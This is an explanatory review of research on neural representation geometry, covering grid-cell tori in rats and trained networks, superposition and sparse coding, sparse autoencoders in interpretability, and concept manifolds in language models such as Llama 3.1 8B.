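In *Not so griddy* (2024), Redman, Acosta and colleagues trained five networks to track two moving agents at once and compared them with five that tracked one. Each network had 4,096 recurrent neurons and navigated a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide. The two-agent networks received both agents' movements, and each target place cell responded to the sum of the two agents' effects.

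The networks learned the task, with an error below 10 centimetres on nearly half of 5,000 test paths. Networks trained on one agent were off by about a metre when given two, while those trained on two could also track one accurately. The two-agent networks had weaker grid patterns and stronger responses to borders and stripes. Some of their neurons tracked where the agents were relative to each other, and removing these did more damage than removing the most grid-like ones. The one-agent networks showed the holes of a torus, but the two-agent networks showed no clear sign of one.

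The missing torus is weaker evidence against the Fourier account than it may seem, because two positions require four coordinates, and no two-dimensional surface could represent every combination. If the network had kept a separate torus for each agent, the combined shape would have had four dimensions. The weaker grid patterns are better evidence of a real change, because two ordinary grid codes added together should still produce a grid when plotted against one agent's position. Redman and colleagues also trained one-agent networks of half the size, and these didn't resemble the two-agent ones, so a shortage of neurons probably didn't cause the change.

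Miolane told the Long Now audience that in this case the torus "quite explodes", that her lab doesn't yet know whether some group of neurons preserves part of it, and that "we don't have the equation".

### From a shared shape to a shared algorithm

How much a shape reveals about a circuit depends on what the neurons represent. The head-direction ring reveals little, because any smooth code that keeps all directions distinct will form one. The torus is more informative. The floor of a room isn't a torus, so finding one indicates that the network tracks position in repeating units, which rules out a simple flat map. But the formula above gives a torus for any system with aligned, repeating maps, so once those maps have been found in two systems, finding the torus in both adds little.

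Different mechanisms can also produce the same shape. Gardner and colleagues note that a torus can come from a continuous attractor network, in which connections among the grid cells hold the activity on the surface, or from a feedforward circuit, in which the pattern comes from the cells' inputs. They favour the attractor because the torus persisted through sleep and across environments, but they can't tell whether the connections have a geometric layout or arose through learning. In the simulations in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, individual grid maps looked similar even when the attractors had different geometries.

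Artificial networks have the same ambiguity because, as Redman and colleagues point out, networks can share the geometry of their activity but differ in their dynamics, or the reverse. They therefore compared how activity changed over time as well as its shape, and disabled selected neurons. Disabling the most grid-like neurons harmed the one-agent networks more than disabling random neurons did, which is evidence that the grid-like neurons contribute to the computation. Similar comparisons between a brain and a network would test Miolane's claim of a common algorithm much better than finding a torus in both does.

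Brains and networks also seem to acquire the torus differently. Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (*Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, 2026) recorded from rat pups and found the torus by the tenth day after birth, before the pups had opened their eyes or begun to walk on four legs. The pups started exploring around day 15, and their internal maps then gradually lined up with the outside world. This early appearance of the torus is compatible with Miolane's suggestion that evolution and gradient descent reached the same solution. It is harder to reconcile with a theory in which a network acquires the torus by practising navigation, unless spontaneous activity in the pup's brain provides equivalent training.

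## Superposition and sparse codes in larger models

A module of grid cells represents only an animal's position, but image and language models have to represent thousands of unrelated things, often several at once, which a single ring or torus can't do. Miolane's account of such models is in the paper by Klindt and colleagues. They argue that networks overlay many features in shared neurons, that sparse coding can separate the features again, and that researchers can check the result through tests with people.

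The preprint dates from March 2025. The final version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, most likely in July. (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's repository dates it to January but lists it in issue 7, and the journal is monthly.) Both versions have the same three steps, but the preprint's abstract describes superposition as networks overlaying concepts linearly, while the published abstract describes it as networks representing "more concepts than they have neurons".

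### Two definitions of superposition

The preprint's wording follows the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 defined superposition as addition:

Ψ(A and B) = Ψ(A) + Ψ(B)

Here Ψ(A) is the activation vector that A produces. A network with a separate neuron for every concept could satisfy this definition.

The published wording is closer to that of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), who used "superposition" in *Toy Models of Superposition* for networks with more features than dimensions. A space of M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to each other, so any further features must have overlapping directions. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference.

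In the simplest case, two features that are never negative share one dimension by pointing opposite ways:

h = f₁ − f₂

estimate of f₁ = max(0, h), estimate of f₂ = max(0, −h)

Both estimates are exact when at most one feature is active. If both features equal 1, h is 0 and both estimates are wrong. But if each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on only one input in 10,000. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial features, and the networks learned opposite pairs like this when the features were sparse. When the features were usually active, the networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions.

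Klindt and colleagues combine the two ideas in the body of the preprint. They define a representation as being in superposition if it is linear in the features and at least some feature directions are not at right angles to each other. Neurons with mixed responses, which are Miolane's main reason for studying populations, don't establish superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features at right angles to each other also produce mixed neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons' axes.

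### Why a nonlinear network might be linear in its features

Suppose every image is generated from a list of hidden features z, with one entry for whether there is an elephant, another for whether something is pink, and so on. A complicated nonlinear process turns z into an image, and a network, also nonlinear, turns the image into an activation vector h(z). Identifiability theory is the study of when the network nevertheless recovers z. Klindt and colleagues rely on a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and others, by which the combined map from z to h is linear if a classifier reaches the lowest possible loss.

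Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, a follow-up by the lead author of the superposition paper, give a derivation that shows why. A classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of its activations, and the difference between two scores fixes the relative probability of those classes. Assume that the true probabilities depend on z in the same way. A perfect classifier must match them, so for any two classes a and b

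(u_a − u_b) · h(z) = (w_a − w_b) · z

where u stands for the weights the network has learned and w for the true ones. The right-hand side is linear in z. If there are enough classes for the differences on the left to span the activation space, h must be linear in z too.

Much of this conclusion comes from the assumption about the true probabilities. Real classifiers also don't reach a perfect minimum, so the theorem gives a reason to expect approximate linearity but doesn't guarantee it.

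Klindt and colleagues tested whether activation vectors add in a vision transformer, a common type of image network. They took AI-generated pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of both together, then compared the sum of the first two activation vectors with the third. Across ten such examples, the sum matched the combined picture's vector significantly better than a baseline (p below 0.00001). The same comparison on raw pixels showed no significant effect (p about 0.88). They also show a match for real photographs of a dog and a cat.

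Ten examples can show that the match is probably not luck, but not how widely it holds, especially since they all used separate, easily named objects in one network. The p-value also doesn't measure how exact the addition is. The baseline, the similarity between the two single-object pictures, is fairly easy to beat because adding two vectors averages away some of what is specific to each. The pixel result partly reduces this concern, since the same averaging gave no significant gain there.

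Exact additivity would be a problem anyway. Klindt and colleagues also report that the vectors for "elephant" and "pink" roughly add up to the one for "pink elephant". But then

elephant + (pink + ball) = (elephant + pink) + ball

and the network could not distinguish an elephant with a pink ball from a pink elephant with a ball. This is the binding problem. Klindt and colleagues describe it with a blue triangle and a red square, and they leave it open. A network could have a separate feature for each combination, but ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 features instead of 20, and each further attribute would multiply the number again.

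### Getting the features back out

If the representation is linear, the activation vector is h = Φz, where Φ is a matrix with one column per feature. With fewer neurons than features, infinitely many lists z produce the same h. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows that the right one can still be found if it is sparse. When at most K of N features are active and Φ is suitable, the number of neurons needed is roughly

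M ≈ K log(N/K)

For 10,000 features with 10 active at a time, this gives 10 × ln(1,000), or about 69 neurons. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the real number could be several times larger and still be far below 10,000. Doubling the number of possible features adds only about 7 neurons, but doubling the number active at a time raises the total to about 124.

Shi and colleagues illustrate why the condition on Φ matters with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The directions are as spread out as possible, but they sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active looks the same as an input with none.

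Nobody knows Φ for a real network, so researchers have to learn it. Sparse coding alternates between two tasks: finding a few features that explain each activation vector, and adjusting the dictionary of directions Θ. Both aim to reduce

‖h − Θẑ‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries of ẑ)

where ẑ is the estimated sparse code and λ sets how strongly to favour sparsity. The search for ẑ is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces it with a single calculation, ẑ = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

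Klindt and colleagues cite a proof by O'Neill and others that SAEs can't achieve the recovery that compressed sensing allows, because an SAE's encoder is too simple. They suggest this may be why SAEs don't always find the same features in different models. They report that adding a layer to the encoder improved both recovery and interpretability.

The network itself can use the features only if its later layers can read them. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout needs a width of nearly K² to work for every possible combination of active features. Vompa's *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) proves that a width of about K log N is enough if the readout only has to work with high probability on a given input. That is probably the more relevant standard for a trained network, which can tolerate rare errors.

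### Too few neurons for the theorem

The identifiability theorem assumes as many neurons as features, but compressed sensing is needed only when there are fewer neurons than features. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the preprint.

Zhou and Klindt have since found that whether a network's optimum is linear depends on how its number of neurons compares with the number of independent combinations of features that affect the labels. If it has at least as many neurons as combinations, the part of its activity that affects the output is linear in the features at the optimum. With fewer neurons, the optimum is generally nonlinear. In a simulation with eight such combinations, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at two, four and six neurons, and both were almost perfect with eight or more.

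This closes the gap for one kind of superposition. Suppose the labels depend on 10,000 sparse features through only 500 combinations of them. A network with 500 neurons can represent those combinations linearly, and sparse coding can recover all 10,000 features, provided no two sparse patterns give the same values for those combinations. In the usual picture of superposition, a network has fewer neurons than its task needs and squeezes the features in. The best representation is then no longer linear, so the new theorem counts against Klindt and colleagues' first step.

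Recovery was also imperfect in Zhou and Klindt's own simulations. A supervised decoder recovered the features almost perfectly, but researchers studying real networks have to use a decoder that learns the directions without supervision. The unsupervised decoder reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true features when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

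They also prove a result that supports the single-neuron doctrine. Under some assumptions about the data, each neuron represents exactly one feature if there are as many neurons as features, activity can't be negative, and training penalises large activity. Miolane's preference for populations of neurons is therefore well founded only for some circuits.

### Testing the features on people

Since the true features of a real network are unknown, Klindt and colleagues use human understanding as a substitute, assuming that a true feature is easier to understand than a mixture of features. In a word intrusion test, people try to pick the odd word out of a list such as "one, two, three, elephant", where all the other words strongly activate the same unit. The odd word is easy to spot if the unit has a clear meaning.

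The main figures in the preprint come from older work by others. In a 2015 experiment by Faruqui and colleagues, people found the intruder 57% of the time with ordinary word vectors and 71% of the time with sparse codes made from them. Agreement among participants rose from 70% to 77%. A 2012 experiment by Murphy and others found a larger improvement, from 46% to 92%, with a different method. Both experiments used word vectors, which give each word one fixed position and are much simpler than a language model's activations.

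Human judgments also depend on context. In the list "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. Klindt and colleagues reply that people probably infer the context from the examples, but concede that scores based on comparing pairs of items are insufficient and call for measures that include context.

A more serious objection is that a high score might not indicate a true feature. Shi and colleagues report that in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. These did not include the word intrusion test, but the result weakens the general assumption that interpretable features must be the right ones.

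### Where sparse autoencoders stand in late 2026

Researchers still use SAEs widely, but they now claim less for them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that four claims need separate evidence: that an SAE recovers the true features, that people can understand them, that the original network computes with them, and that they are useful for some task. Klindt and colleagues' three steps address recovery and understanding, but not whether the network uses the features.

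Simpler methods are often as useful as SAEs, or more so. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether SAEs help detect concepts in language models under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data. According to the summary posted by MATS, a research programme, simple baselines without SAEs did about as well, although the researchers did not rule out benefits on other tasks. In a benchmark on controlling which language a model writes in, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for directions taken straight from the activations and 42.3 for SAE features. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues think SAEs are most worthwhile when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for and want a reusable set of features.

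Anthropic uses SAEs in roughly this way. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, its interpretability team calls SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors" and says it uses features to monitor transcripts for concerning conduct. One practical problem the team describes is that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In one experiment, the team trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. An AI judge preferred its descriptions for completeness 77% of the time, but they were worse for identifying one turn among ten (74% against 95%).

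This is better evidence for Miolane's practical claim than anything in her lab's statements, because sparse codes help people examine large models for safety problems. It doesn't depend on the identifiability theorem, though, since Anthropic's team can find a feature useful without any guarantee that it is one of the network's true features.

Sparse codes may also help with her aim of a single theory of brains and machines. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, found that vision networks matched each other and brain recordings more closely when sparse codes replaced the networks' neurons. Zhou and Klindt tested the related prediction that more interpretable neurons are more likely to have a counterpart in another system. The prediction held in all 12 comparisons between vision networks. Between two macaques,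 the correlations were weak (0.16 and 0.14), and neither was statistically significant.

### Straight directions and curved surfaces

Sparse coding treats a feature as a direction and distance along it as the feature's strength. In Miolane's work on groups and grid cells, the meaningful object is a whole ring or torus. Both ideas are central to her view, but they are not automatically compatible.

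A ring takes up two dimensions. The point at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so the activation vector is linear in cos θ and sin θ but not in θ. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022 that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. The interpretability company Goodfire writes in *The World Inside Neural Networks* that "linear" has several definitions, some of which allow curves.

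Sparsity is harder to reconcile with a ring, because the cosine and sine are both non-zero at almost every angle. An SAE can avoid this by giving each stretch of the ring its own feature, but then no single feature represents the angle. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that some properties, such as an object's orientation, don't fit their framework of straight directions. They cite extensions of compressed sensing to manifolds as a reason to think recovery is still possible. Zhou and Klindt leave features of this kind to future work, so their proofs don't yet cover the shapes Miolane studies most.

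One way to combine the two ideas is to superpose whole manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a paper from Goodfire, write an activation vector as

x = sum of f_i(m_i) over the few manifolds i that are active

where m_i is a position on manifold i and f_i places it in activation space. A straight direction is the special case in which the manifold is a ray. What is sparse here is the choice of manifolds, and all the coordinates of an active one can be non-zero. Bhalla and colleagues present this as a model to reason with and don't assert that networks follow it.

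They prove that an ideal sparse decoder can represent a manifold compactly, with one small group of directions, if the directions in its dictionary overlap little enough. For a manifold that fits in k dimensions, the cosine of the angle between any two directions must stay below 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for a ring. In tests on artificial mixtures of circles, tori and other shapes, trained SAEs came close to this, but only at the right level of sparsity.

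Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as years, days of the week, colours and temperature. The activations for these concepts formed smooth curves and surfaces, but the SAEs spread each curve or surface over many partly redundant features. For years, some features responded to the final digit and others to the decade. In its plain-language account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire compares this to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant.

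Grouping features by how they fire together recovered several of these surfaces. It also found one that nobody had looked for, which tracked how uncertain scientific measurements are. But Bhalla and colleagues call such repairs unreliable and want new methods that look for manifolds from the start. They also call manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models, which is too strong, because they mostly chose concepts that vary continuously. Shi and colleagues say more cautiously that curved structures exist but their prevalence is unknown.

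The basic superposition account also doesn't explain how directions are arranged. Directions only need to overlap little to limit interference, and it doesn't matter which ones are neighbours. Yet language models place the months on a circle in calendar order. Shuffling the months around the circle would remove this order without changing the total interference.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain the order without assuming a curved feature. They trained a small network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Each month was a separate yes-or-no feature, but the network still arranged the months in a circle. Neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages, so overlap between their directions helps the network reconstruct them. The circle was already present in the word counts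 before training. This is expected from Fourier analysis, because if the correlation between two months falls with their distance around the year, the strongest patterns in the data are a cosine and a sine.

Their explanation meets Miolane's standard better than simply reporting a circle would, because it also indicates when the circle should disappear. In a simplified version with 12 features, the network formed a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs when it had between six and ten, and separate directions when it had 12. However, the explanation differs from the one for clock arithmetic, where the network needs the circle to add. Here the circle is an efficient way to store correlated words.

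Finding a circle in a language model therefore doesn't show whether the model computes with it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to settle this by moving activations smoothly from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's answers also changed smoothly. This shows that the region of activation space affects the output. It is weaker evidence about the model's normal computation, because an edit can change an answer through a route the model doesn't otherwise use, as Lamsiyah and colleagues warn.
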